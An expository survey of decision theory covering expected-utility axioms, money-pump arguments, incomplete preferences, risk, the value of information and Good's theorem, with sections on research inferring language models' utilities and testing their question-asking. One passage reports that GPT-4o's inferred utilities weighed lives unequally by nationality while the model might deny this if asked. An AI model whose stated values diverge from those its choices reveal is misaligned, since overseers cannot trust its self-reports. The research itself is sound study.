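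They proved that preferences satisfy all four exactly when utilities can be assigned to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The assignment is unique except for its zero and unit, which are as arbitrary as those of Celsius and Fahrenheit.

To see how the proof works, suppose the best prize is 100, with a utility of 1, and the worst is nothing, with a utility of 0. Continuity implies that some chance of winning 100 is as good to the agent as 50 for certain. If that chance is 0.7, then 50 has a utility of 0.7. Independence means that replacing a prize of 50 in a lottery with a 0.7 chance of 100 makes the lottery no better or worse. Replacing every intermediate prize this way reduces each lottery to a single chance of winning 100. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

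Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. The statistician Leonard Savage removed this assumption in 1954 by considering acts whose outcomes depend on an unknown state of the world, such as cracking one more egg into an omelette when the egg may be rotten. His best-known axiom, the sure-thing principle, applies to two acts that have the same result if some event does not occur. The agent's preference between them should depend only on what happens if the event does occur. From preferences that satisfy all his axioms, Savage derived a utility function and a unique set of credences.

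Neither theorem shows that the agent calculates anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think utility measures something real, such as strength of desire, while others treat it as a convenient summary of preferences. If it is only a summary, telling an agent to maximize expected utility amounts to telling it to obey the axioms, which need a separate defence.

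### Paying to stand still

The best-known defence is the money pump, a series of trades in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes an academic who is offered a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A) in 1955. She prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), because it is more prestigious for only slightly less money. For the same reason, she prefers B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). But she prefers C to A, because it pays a lot more. The dean lets her swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and takes a $20 bribe each time. She ends up with her original contract and $60 poorer, and the same trades can then be repeated.

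This pump fails against anyone who knows the sequence in advance. She would realise that taking B leads to paying for A, and she would rather keep C, so she would stop there. Gustafsson therefore uses a different series of offers. She again begins with A, but the dean asks for the fee first, and the trading ends if she accepts an offer. The table starts with the last offer and moves backwards, which is the order in which she would reason.

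| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | C | A, free of charge | Accept C |
| Middle | B | The last offer, where she would take C | Accept B |
| Opening | A, less a small fee | The middle offer, where she would take B | Accept A, less the fee |

She pays at once for a contract she could have kept for free by declining every offer. Gustafsson accepts that paying is sensible, given what she would do later. He faults her preferences, because they make it impossible for her to rely on herself to keep A.

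### Options an agent cannot rank

An agent that has to end up with one of two options can still violate completeness, because it can pick one without either preferring it or being indifferent between the two. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who was exactly indifferent would take the egg if a dollar came with it. If the person still has no preference after the dollar is added, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent such preferences.

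A gap can also leave an agent open to exploitation, though the agent can avoid it. An agent that owns the egg might swap it for the album and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since it has no preference against either trade. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg, it will then refuse the egg minus a dollar. This policy never requires it to act against a preference, because it has none between the album and the egg minus a dollar. The academic with cyclic preferences, by contrast, could keep A for free only by turning down C at the last offer, although she prefers C.

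Gustafsson's case for completeness depends on a principle he calls decision-tree separability, under which only what the agent can still reach affects whether a choice is rational. On this view, the egg that the agent gave up is irrelevant. Thornley answers that he is disputing the prediction that advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility. Writers on AI safety have often defended this prediction on the grounds that "coherence theorems" show that any other agent is liable to choose something it likes less than what it could have had. Even if separability were a requirement of rationality, an AI system could still keep track of what it had turned down.

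Thornley examined the theorems that these writers cite. Those of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage do not involve losses. Dutch book theorems constrain an agent's credences, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns inferior policies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms also assume completeness.

In the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, critics objected that the title depends on too narrow a definition. They use "coherence theorem" for any proof that an agent following certain principles will have a certain property. They also denied that most of the writers in question had made so strong a prediction. Thornley was willing to accept the wider definition but pointed out that it does not make the inference valid. He is right, since none of the theorems he examined shows that an agent must either maximize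 expected utility or risk a needless loss.

Another reply is that an agent with gaps in its preferences misses gains it could have had. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) describe two people who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. The first ranks pepperoni above mushroom above anchovy, and the second ranks anchovy above pepperoni above mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of these. The first vetoes every move from mushroom to anchovy, and the second vetoes every move from anchovy to pepperoni. They could instead agree to give up these vetoes with certain probabilities, chosen so that they get anchovy as often as before but pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Both would prefer this. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with such gaps has an incentive to fill them in. They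 acknowledge that the pair look ahead when making the agreement but consider only the current trade when trading.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) presents theorems about agents that always plan ahead. Such an agent may follow any plan it finds acceptable, as long as no other acceptable plan was better at an earlier stage. It then never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even if it leaves the gaps in its preferences unfilled. The agent may settle on a plan arbitrarily, though an observer might think it has acquired a preference. The article compares it to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. The mule picks a direction arbitrarily, even though anyone can predict where it will end up once it starts walking. The pizza sharers' trouble thus seems to come more from judging each trade on its own than from the gap in their preferences.

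### Risk and unknown odds

Expected utility theory allows for caution about money. If a second million adds less utility than the first, an agent can reasonably prefer one million for certain to an even chance of two million. The economist Maurice Allais described choices that no assignment of utilities can explain. Many people prefer one million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. If nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that 0.11*u*(1 million) is greater than 0.10*u*(5 million), and the second implies the reverse, so together they violate independence.

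The philosopher Lara Buchak defends such preferences with a theory in which agents can give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. For example, an agent might start from the worst outcome and weight each improvement by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. If this agent values five million twice as much as one million, it assigns a value of 1 to the certain million and 0.9901 to the three-way lottery. It assigns 0.0121 to the 11% chance of one million and 0.02 to the 10% chance of five million, so it makes both choices that Allais described.

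The main objection concerns choices over time. Suppose a draw gives the agent an 11% chance of getting to choose between one million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of five million. Otherwise, the agent gets a million in one version of the game and nothing in the other. In advance, it plans to take the million in the first version and to gamble in the second. But when it has to choose, it faces the same two options in both versions. If only those options matter, it will abandon one of its plans, and it would have paid beforehand to have the choice taken away. It could stick to the plan instead, but then it would be acting against its preference at the time. Gustafsson argues that a money pump works against agents that violate independence, though for continuity he finds only an argument that is almost a money pump. Defenders of rival theories can answer that their agents escape such traps,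 or that falling into one is not always irrational.

Daniel Ellsberg's example challenges the use of a single credence. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests a credence in black below 1/3. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests a credence in black above 1/3. One proposal is to consider every credence consistent with the evidence and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility. If the prize is worth 1, red scores 1/3 and black 0, while "black or yellow" scores 2/3 and "red or yellow" 1/3, which fits the usual choices. Whether these choices are rational depends partly on the epistemic question of whether thin evidence can support an exact credence.

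### Whether goals can be irrational

All these theories take the agent's basic goals as given. David Hume thought that reason could not judge those goals. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he wrote that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. He thought a preference could be unreasonable only if it rested on a false belief or led to the choice of ineffective means.

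On modern desire-based theories, an agent has reason to do whatever best satisfies its strongest basic desires. Someone who wants health above all but intends to light a cigarette out of habit is still open to criticism, because the intention conflicts with that desire. On value-based theories, the desires themselves can also be criticized. Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. His preferences can satisfy every axiom, and he has no false beliefs about what agony is like. Parfit thought the man was plainly irrational, but a follower of Hume has to call him strange rather than irrational.

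One argument against Hume's view starts from the premise that a reason to pursue an end gives an agent a reason to take the means to it. If that were the only truth about reasons, there would be no reason to pursue any end, and so no reason to take the means. A desire-based theorist can reply that desiring the end supplies the reason to pursue it. This answers the objection, but it goes beyond any principle about means because it is a claim about which ends give an agent reasons.

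The money-pump argument raises the same dispute. The academic could say that "contract A, bought when I could have had it for free" is a different outcome from contract A, and that she likes it. If agents may distinguish outcomes however they like, any series of choices fits some set of coherent preferences. Gustafsson therefore counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference, which already limits goals. A follower of Hume could instead ask whether the academic does care about it. If she enjoys paying deans, she has lost nothing by her own standards. This test is enough to judge instrumental rationality, but only if there is evidence of her goals besides the choices being judged.

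### Preferences inferred from language models' choices

For language models, such evidence is hard to get, so researchers infer utilities from choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted utilities that best predicted the answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the quarter expected from random answers. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

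The low rate of cycles is good evidence of transitivity. The evidence for completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues treated more decisive and consistent answers as a sign of completeness, but the prompt allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer, so a model with a preferential gap would also have had to pick one. Slightly improving one option, as with the dollar and the egg, would be a better test.

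Coherence also did not make the models' values acceptable. In the utilities inferred for GPT-4o, one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, though the model might deny this preference if asked directly.

In these comparisons the models mostly ranked outcomes described as certain. When the outcome is uncertain, a choice reflects both credences and utilities, and an observer needs more information to separate them. If the controller keeps the pump running after an alarm, its credence in a fault may be below 0.2, or it may have the correct credence of 4/13 and regard a miss as less than 2.25 times as bad as a false alarm.

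Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, dealt with this by asking models for their beliefs and decisions separately. They gave four models descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or one of two childhood conditions. In one conversation a model stated the probability of illness, and in another it diagnosed illness, diagnosed no illness or deferred. The researchers then calculated which relative costs of false positives, false negatives and deferrals would best explain the decisions. Deferring makes sense at intermediate probabilities. For example, if the pump controller could defer to an expert at a cost of 5, it should do so whenever its credence in a fault was between 0.125 and 0.5.

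The table gives the percentage of decisions that minimized expected cost, given the probabilities and the costs in question.

| | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its decisions | Inferred costs, with the true probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 99% |

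The models' stated priorities predicted their decisions poorly. The comparison somewhat favors the inferred costs, since the researchers chose them to fit those decisions. A model that almost always defers also looks highly consistent if deferring is treated as having almost no cost, and some models did almost always defer when the prompt gave no probability.

Yamin and colleagues also tried to change the models' priorities by stating in the prompt how costly each kind of error was. The inferred costs usually moved towards the stated ones, but many stopped short and some overshot. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning, in 25% with minimal reasoning, and most often for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers predicted how much the instructions would help if the model adopted the stated costs exactly, and these predictions correlated at 0.56 with the actual benefit.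 The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used the costs the model had in effect adopted. The instructions therefore worked largely by changing the model's priorities, as intended.

Giving the models the true probability of illness appeared to change more than their beliefs. If it had corrected only their beliefs, the improvement should have been largest where those beliefs had done the most harm, but the correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 when the researchers also allowed for a change in the inferred utilities. The models acted as if deferring had become worse relative to a wrong diagnosis. Credences and utilities are separate inputs to the expected-utility formula, and an agent can revise one without changing the other, but these models did not keep them separate. Anyone who corrects such a model's probabilities therefore also needs to check how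 it now weighs the errors.

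## When more information is worth having

So far the controller has received its sensor readings automatically. Usually an agent has to decide whether to gather information, which takes money, time or effort. This is a choice like any other, so the agent can make it with the credences and utilities it already has.

### What a reading is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after learning something instead of before. Without the sensor, the controller has a credence of 0.1 in a fault. Stopping the pump has an expected cost of 9 and running it an expected cost of 4.0, so the controller runs it. With the sensor, it will stop the pump after an alarm and run it otherwise. In 1,000 typical cases it will stop 180 sound pumps, losing 1,800, and run 20 faulty ones, losing 800. The average loss is 2.6 per pump, so the reading is worth 4.0 − 2.6 = 1.4, and the controller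 should take it only if it costs less than that. A sensor that never erred would be worth 4.0, the most that any information about the pump's condition could be worth.

A sensor reading has this kind of value only if it might change what the agent does. The same sensor can therefore be valuable or worthless, depending on the controller's initial credence.

| Credence in a fault before the reading | Expected cost without the sensor | Expected cost with the sensor | Value of the reading |
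|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

If the controller's credence starts at 0.01, an alarm raises it only to 0.04, below the decision threshold of 0.2, so the controller runs the pump whether or not the alarm sounds. If it starts at 0.5, silence lowers it only to 0.2, where stopping is still as good as running. The reading is worth most when the credence starts at the threshold, where the controller has the least reason to prefer one action, rather than at 0.5, where it is least sure about the pump.

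The value of a second reading depends on the result of the first. If the sensor's errors are independent, a second reading is worth 3.1 after an alarm, because silence on the second reading would return the credence to 0.1 and the controller would avoid stopping a pump that is probably sound. After silence, a second reading is worth nothing, because even an alarm would only return the credence to 0.1 and the controller would still run the pump.

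Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, points out that the same method covers realistic inquiries. The agent takes the value of each way of gathering information, subtracts its disutility, which may differ between situations, and compares the results with one another and with the value of doing something else entirely. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can look out of the window, check a forecast, do both, or make a sandwich instead.

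### Good's theorem

If looking costs nothing, the calculation has a general answer. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets it out in a few lines. Let *a* stand for the available actions and *e* for the possible results of looking, and let EU(*a* | *e*) be the expected utility of *a* after the agent conditionalizes on *e*. The present expected utility of an action is the average of these values, weighted by the agent's credences in the results. The two options are then worth:

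- Choosing now: maxₐ Σₑ *p*(*e*) EU(*a* | *e*)
- Looking first: Σₑ *p*(*e*) maxₐ EU(*a* | *e*)

An agent that chooses now has to pick a single action for all results, while an agent that looks first can pick a different action for each. Given any result, the best action is at least as good as the one the agent would have chosen without looking. This is true of every term in the sum, so the total for looking first cannot be lower than the total for choosing now. It is higher if some result with a credence above 0 would make the agent's present choice worse than another action.

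Others had found the idea before Good. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) discusses a neglected version that Hosiasson published in 1931. Skyrms describes two manuscript pages from the 1920s in which Frank Ramsey sketched another.

The theorem concerns expected utility, so true information can still lead to a worse outcome. Pettigrew imagines someone who divides her credence equally between sun, wind and rain. Staying in is worth 8 whatever the weather. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, which averages 7, so she stays in. If she learns that it is not raining, going out is worth 10 on average, so she goes. If it is windy, she gets 6 instead of the 8 she would have got by staying in. But before she learns whether it is raining, her expected utility is about 9.3 if she finds out and 8 if she doesn't.

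The proof needs all of the following assumptions:

- Looking is free, in time and discomfort as well as money.
- Looking does not alter the state of the world, the available actions or the value of their outcomes.
- The agent's choice has no bearing on which state the world is in, either as a cause or as evidence.
- The results are true, exactly one of them will occur, and the agent can tell which one it has received.
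- The agent has exact credences that obey the probability rules.
- It ranks actions by expected utility, both now and later.
- It is certain that it will conditionalize on the result and then choose the best action.

Skyrms illustrates the second assumption with a scene from an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry, and when he needs it, he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check.

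Some of the theorem's conditions can be loosened. Paul Graves extended it to uncertain evidence, such as a half-heard alarm, provided the agent trusts the resulting change in its credences. Pettigrew shows that the theorem also holds when the agent is unsure which decision it will face, if it updates when it learns which one it faces.

### Risk and imprecise credences

An agent that does not maximize expected utility may refuse free evidence. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow 2019) uses a version of Allais's lotteries with 100 tickets. The safe option pays $1,000 on every ticket. The risky option pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11, and $1,000 on the rest. Suppose the agent values money in proportion to its amount but squares probabilities, like the earlier follower of Buchak's theory. It then values the risky option at $990 and prefers the safe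 one.

Someone now offers to tell the agent, for free, whether its ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is not, both options pay $1,000. If it is, the risky option gives a 10-in-11 chance of $2,000, which the agent values at $1,653, so the agent will take it. Finding out and then choosing therefore pays the same as the risky option on every ticket. Since the agent prefers the safe option, it should refuse the information, and it would pay up to $9.90 to avoid finding out.

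Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, traces such refusals to the risk of misleading evidence. On ticket 1, the information leads the agent to give up $1,000 and get nothing. The chance of helpful evidence always makes up for this risk if the agent maximizes expected utility, but it may not if the agent gives extra weight to bad outcomes. That extra weight can also make information more valuable. A controller that squared probabilities in this way would value the pump sensor at 2.8 instead of 1.4, because the sensor cuts the chance of the worst outcome, running a faulty pump, from 10% to 2%.

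Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, among others, have shown that imprecise credences cause similar trouble. With Ellsberg's urn, an agent that judges each bet by its lowest expected utility prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Suppose it can first find out whether the ball is yellow. If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it is not, the chance of black might be 0 while the chance of red is at least 1/3, so the agent will switch to "red or yellow", the bet it liked less before looking.

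Information can even make an agent's credences less precise whatever the agent learns, an effect called dilation. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and draws a ball from an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportion. The agent will be told whether the results match, with heads and black or tails and white counting as a match. Beforehand, its credence in heads is exactly 0.5. If it hears that they match, the coin landed heads only if the ball is black, and the chance of that could be anything from 0 to 1. If it hears that they don't match, the coin landed heads only if the ball is white, and the range is the same. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that an agent with this kind of uncertainty is sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant to what the agent is trying to predict.

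These agents may be right to refuse, or their theories of choice may be mistaken. Critics can argue that no good theory would have an agent pay to stay ignorant. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2022) takes a middle course, favouring theories that permit imprecise agents to avoid free evidence over theories that oblige them to. Another reply is that the trouble comes from what the agent expects to do later. If the lottery player could look and still keep to the safe option, looking would do no harm. Campbell-Moore and Salow accept that such resolve restores the value of evidence, but consider this somewhat trivial, since an agent that can always carry out a plan to ignore the result cannot lose by receiving it. Whether a rational agent can have such resolve was also in dispute in the debate over plans and money pumps.

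### Distrust, unclear answers and other agents

An agent that maximizes expected utility with exact credences can also have good reason to refuse a free reading if it doubts its own later reasoning. Suppose the controller thinks it might confuse the two signals, running the pump after an alarm and stopping it after silence. Confusing them would raise the expected cost from 2.6 to 10.4. If the controller thinks the chance of confusion is above about 18%, it expects to do better by running the pump without a reading.

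Skyrms gives more dramatic cases, such as a prisoner who expects a captor to make him update on the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. Similarly, Ulysses had himself tied up because he expected the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks were harmless. For more information to be worth having, an agent needs to trust its future credences. If it supposes that it will later have a credence of 0.7 in some claim, its present credence in the claim, given that supposition, should also be 0.7. Ulysses did not trust his later credences. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that ordinary agents have good reasons to be unsure how they will update, so rationality can require them to prefer ignorance.

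Evidence may also be hard to interpret. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Its owner will say "rose or teal" if it is either of those, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. Both statements are true, but an agent that conditionalizes only on what the owner says ends up with a credence of 1/2 in teal either way. It will then accept a gamble that gains 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 if it is not. By the agent's present credences, the gamble loses 1/3 on average, so the agent would rather not ask.

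The agent in this case can do better by updating on the fact that the owner gave that answer. The answer "teal or ochre" then proves that the handkerchief is ochre, and asking becomes worth 1/3. This works only if the agent knows exactly what evidence it has received. Someone who glances at a clock with no numbers may not know exactly which times the glance has ruled out.

Evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good the news of it would be, violates the assumption that choices carry no information about the state of the world. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000. An agent following the theory takes only the closed box, since doing so is evidence that the million is there. Skyrms adds the offer of a free look inside. After looking, the agent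 would take both boxes whatever it saw, because that would gain it an extra $1,000. Since taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty, the agent declines to look. Good's theorem holds under causal decision theory, which counts only what an action would bring about. Skyrms counts the refusal to look against evidential decision theory, though a supporter of the theory could regard looking as one more choice that carries bad news.

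Free information can leave an agent worse off if others know the agent has it. Suppose that a pump is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A sound one is worth 80 to its owner and 100 to a buyer, and a faulty one is worth nothing to either. If neither of them knows its condition, it is worth 40 to the owner and 50 to the buyer, and they can agree on a price of 45. If the buyer knows that the owner has tested the pump for free, the buyer will refuse this deal, because the owner would sell only a faulty pump below 80. At 80 or more the owner would sell either kind, but the pump is worth only 50 on average to the buyer. The owner therefore keeps a pump worth 40 on average, 5 less than the sale would have brought. If the test were secret, the owner could keep a sound pump and sell a faulty one for 45, averaging 62.5, so the loss comes from the buyer's reaction rather than from the knowledge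 itself.

These refusals are easier to defend than those that depend on a special attitude to risk, because the owner and the self-doubting controller are maximizing expected utility. They refuse to look because looking would have effects that Good's theorem assumes are absent.

### Curiosity as part of the goal

In all these cases, information matters only for what the agent will do with it, but people do not seem to seek information for that reason alone. *Uncertainty and Denial* (Pierson and Goodman, 2014) studied people who wanted to know whether they would gain or lose money although they had no obvious decision to make. Classical decision theory predicts that they would not care. People also decline free medical tests that could guide their treatment. A defender of the classical theory can say that knowing has its own utility because it is pleasant or frightening. That fits the behaviour,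 but it makes the theory harder to test unless there is evidence of how people feel about knowing besides their choice to look.

Designers of artificial agents often add such a utility deliberately. In general form, the agent rates each action *a* by

EU(*a*) + *λ* × *I*(*a*),

where *I*(*a*) measures how much the agent expects to learn and *λ* sets how much utility it would give up for each unit of learning. With *λ* at 0, the agent seeks information only for its use.

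Exploration bonuses are the most common version. They come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. A well-known rule called UCB1, for rewards between 0 and 1, gives each action the score

average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* ÷ *n*),

where *n* is the number of times the agent has tried the action and *t* is the number of trials of all actions together. The second term shrinks as the agent gains experience of an action. Suppose one repair method has worked 60 times out of 100 and another 2 times out of 4. Their scores are 0.90 and 2.02, so the agent tries the second method, despite its poorer record.

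This is sensible if the agent has a thousand repairs ahead of it, because four trials are too few to rule out that the second method is better. An agent with unlimited computing power could calculate how much each trial would improve all its later choices, and would need no bonus. For most real agents that calculation is too long, and the bonus is a substitute that takes little computation. It works poorly on the last repair, when the agent has no later choice in which to use what it learns.

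Active inference, a theory of perception and action associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, puts a similar term into the objective itself. An agent prefers plans with a high value of

E[ln *p̃*(*o*)] + E[information gain].

The first, pragmatic term is high when the agent expects the observations *o* that it wants, with *p̃* expressing its preferences as probabilities. The second, epistemic term is based on information gain, which measures how far an observation moves the agent's credences. It is the average of ln(new credence ÷ old credence), weighted by the new credences. There is no separate *λ*, because both terms are on the same logarithmic scale. How much the agent will give up to learn something therefore depends on how sharply *p̃* separates good observations from bad ones.

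The epistemic term is useful when rewards are rare or distant, because it gives the agent a reason to explore before it has found any. It can also help an agent that does not yet know which decisions it will face. But information gain differs from the value of information. When the controller's credence in a fault is 0.1, one reading of the pump sensor has an expected information gain of 0.07 and is worth 1.4 for the choice between stopping and running. When the credence is 0.5, the expected gain rises to 0.19 but the reading is worth nothing for that choice, so a controller that sought information gain would give the reading higher priority when it could not improve the decision.

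An agent that gets a bonus whenever its predictions fail may keep watching a screen of random static, because the static never becomes predictable. Rewarding expected information gain instead avoids this problem once the agent knows that the static is random, since there is nothing left to learn from it. But the agent may still gather information that is irrelevant to its goals, such as the number of rivets on a pump's casing.

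### Information seeking by language models

A language model that receives an incomplete request has to notice what is missing before it can ask for it. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests this with problems that lack exactly one necessary fact. In a simple case, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the goal is to find how many are left. The model has to pick from a list of possible questions one whose answer would make the problem solvable. Here it should ask how many eggs Janet had at first.

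The benchmark has four parts. Two contain similar school mathematics problems, written in words in one and as equations in the other. In the logic problems, the model is given rules about a person called Alice, such as that she is stubborn if she is jittery and strange, and must work out whether she has another property. In the planning problems, it must find the shortest way to rearrange blocks whose starting positions are only partly known. Some planning problems can be solved without asking a question, and the model should recognise these.

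| Correct choices, without examples or step-by-step prompting | Logic | Planning | Mathematics in words | Mathematics as equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 50% | 42% | 91% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37% | 47% | 85% | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30% | 8% | 91% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 24% | 87% | 97% |

Li and colleagues ran these tests between June 2024 and March 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. The mathematics problems are smaller than the others, averaging about four variables, compared with 38 in logic and 46 in planning. Prompting the models to reason step by step had mixed effects. In planning, it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 8% to 34% but lowered GPT-4o's from 24% to 16%. When the models could answer "not sure" in planning, they tended not to.

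To find out whether the models could not solve the problems, Li and colleagues put the missing fact back and asked for a solution. They then considered only the problems that a model had solved in at least one completed form. In planning, this raised Gemini's accuracy at picking the question from 47% to 54%. In logic it stayed at 37%, because Gemini had solved a completed form of every problem. This suggests that knowing what to ask is a separate skill from solving the problem. The evidence from logic is weaker than it looks, since each answer is true or false and a lucky guess on one completed form was enough for a problem to count as solved.

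QuestBench measures whether a model can recognise a useful question, but asking takes no effort, so the model doesn't have to judge whether an answer is worth getting. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) considers that wider decision. It proposes that an agent built on a language model should judge whether its evidence is ready for the choice before committing itself. If it isn't, the agent can acquire a fact it lacks, transform its evidence into a more usable form, or probe the world to produce a revealing response. For the pump, these might mean reading the sensor, turning its percentages into counts out of 1,000 pumps, and briefly raising the load to see whether the pump shakes.

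Liu and colleagues use the rule from the pump calculation to choose among such actions. The agent takes the action with the highest expected value for its later decision after subtracting the action's cost. If no action has a positive net value, the agent commits immediately. They add that the rule can rank only the actions available to the agent. If its designers provide only a search tool, the agent cannot run an experiment, however accurately it estimates the value of doing so.

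Good's theorem does not cover the value of putting existing evidence into another form. The theorem assumes an ideal agent that has already drawn every conclusion its evidence supports, so it gains nothing from the change. A real agent can gain a great deal, and the value of its actions therefore includes the value of any computation they perform.

Liu and colleagues ran no experiments, so their claim that agents need all three abilities is a proposal. They point to existing systems that search, reorganise text or carry out simulated experiments, but say that none yet chooses among all three kinds of action and justifies both acting and stopping. They also outline a test in which researchers would keep the model and task fixed and vary which of the three kinds of action the model could take. In one condition, researchers would tell the model which action it needed, and in another they would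 only make that action available. If the model succeeded only in the first condition, it could carry out the action but could not recognise when it needed to.

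## Whether reaching goals requires accurate beliefs

Agents gather information to make better choices, but they can often choose well without accurate beliefs. After an alarm, the evidence supports a credence of 4/13 in a fault, and the controller should stop the pump. A credence of 0.25, or the 0.8 that comes from neglecting the base rate, would lead to the same decision, because both are above the threshold of 0.2 for stopping the pump.

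### From one decision to many

How much an error in a credence worsens a single decision has little to do with the size of the error. A credence of 0.19 is much closer than 0.8 to the accurate credence of 4/13, but a controller with a credence of 0.19 would keep running the pump, at an expected cost of 12.3. The best available action has an expected cost of 6.9, so the controller's regret, which is the difference between the two, is 5.4. A credence of 0 would lead to the same regret.

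Few agents use a belief only once, however. The controller might use the same credence to decide whether to order a spare part or warn the next shift, and each of these decisions has its own threshold. Suppose that acting when there is no fault costs *t* and failing to act when there is one costs 1 − *t*, where *t* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The decision threshold is *t* ÷ (*t* + 1 − *t*) = *t*, so an agent with credence *p* acts whenever *t* is below *p*. Its average loss depends on whether there is a fault:

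- If there is, the agent loses 1 − *t* whenever *t* is above *p*, which averages ∫ₚ¹ (1 − *t*) d*t* = (1 − *p*)²/2.
- If there isn't, it loses *t* whenever *t* is below *p*, which averages ∫₀ᵖ *t* d*t* = *p*²/2.

Whether the proposition is true or false, an agent that acts on its credence with no idea which threshold it will face loses half the squared error of that credence. Squared error, one of many measures of accuracy, therefore also measures the loss from acting on a credence in this situation.

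If the evidence supports a credence of *q* but the agent acts on *p*, it chooses wrongly only when the threshold *t* lies between *p* and *q*, and its regret is then the distance from *t* to *q*. Averaged over thresholds, the regret is (*p* − *q*)²/2. Doubling an error quadruples the average regret, because the error changes twice as many decisions and the average regret from each wrong decision also doubles.

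| Credence after an alarm | Regret in the pump decision | Average regret over all thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (neglects the base rate) | 0 | 0.121 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 0.19 | 5.4 | 0.007 |
| 1/37 (has the sensor backwards) | 5.4 | 0.039 |

The costs of the two mistakes add up to 50 for the pump and to 1 in the average, so the two columns have different scales and only the order within each column matters. The credence of 0.8 is harmless at the pump but is the worst of the four when averaged over all decisions.

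### The guidance value of a credence

In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish proved a much more general result, which Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017) explains for philosophers. Each threshold *t* has a weight *m*(*t*), the probability density of facing a decision with that threshold multiplied by the expected stakes. The average loss is then ∫ₚ¹ (1 − *t*)*m*(*t*) d*t* if the claim is true and ∫₀ᵖ *t m*(*t*) d*t* if it is false. Whatever the weights, this is a proper scoring rule, so an agent never expects to do better by acting on a credence other than its own. If almost every threshold has some weight, the rule is strictly proper. Conversely, apart from some uninteresting exceptions, every proper scoring rule is an average over threshold decisions with some choice of weights.

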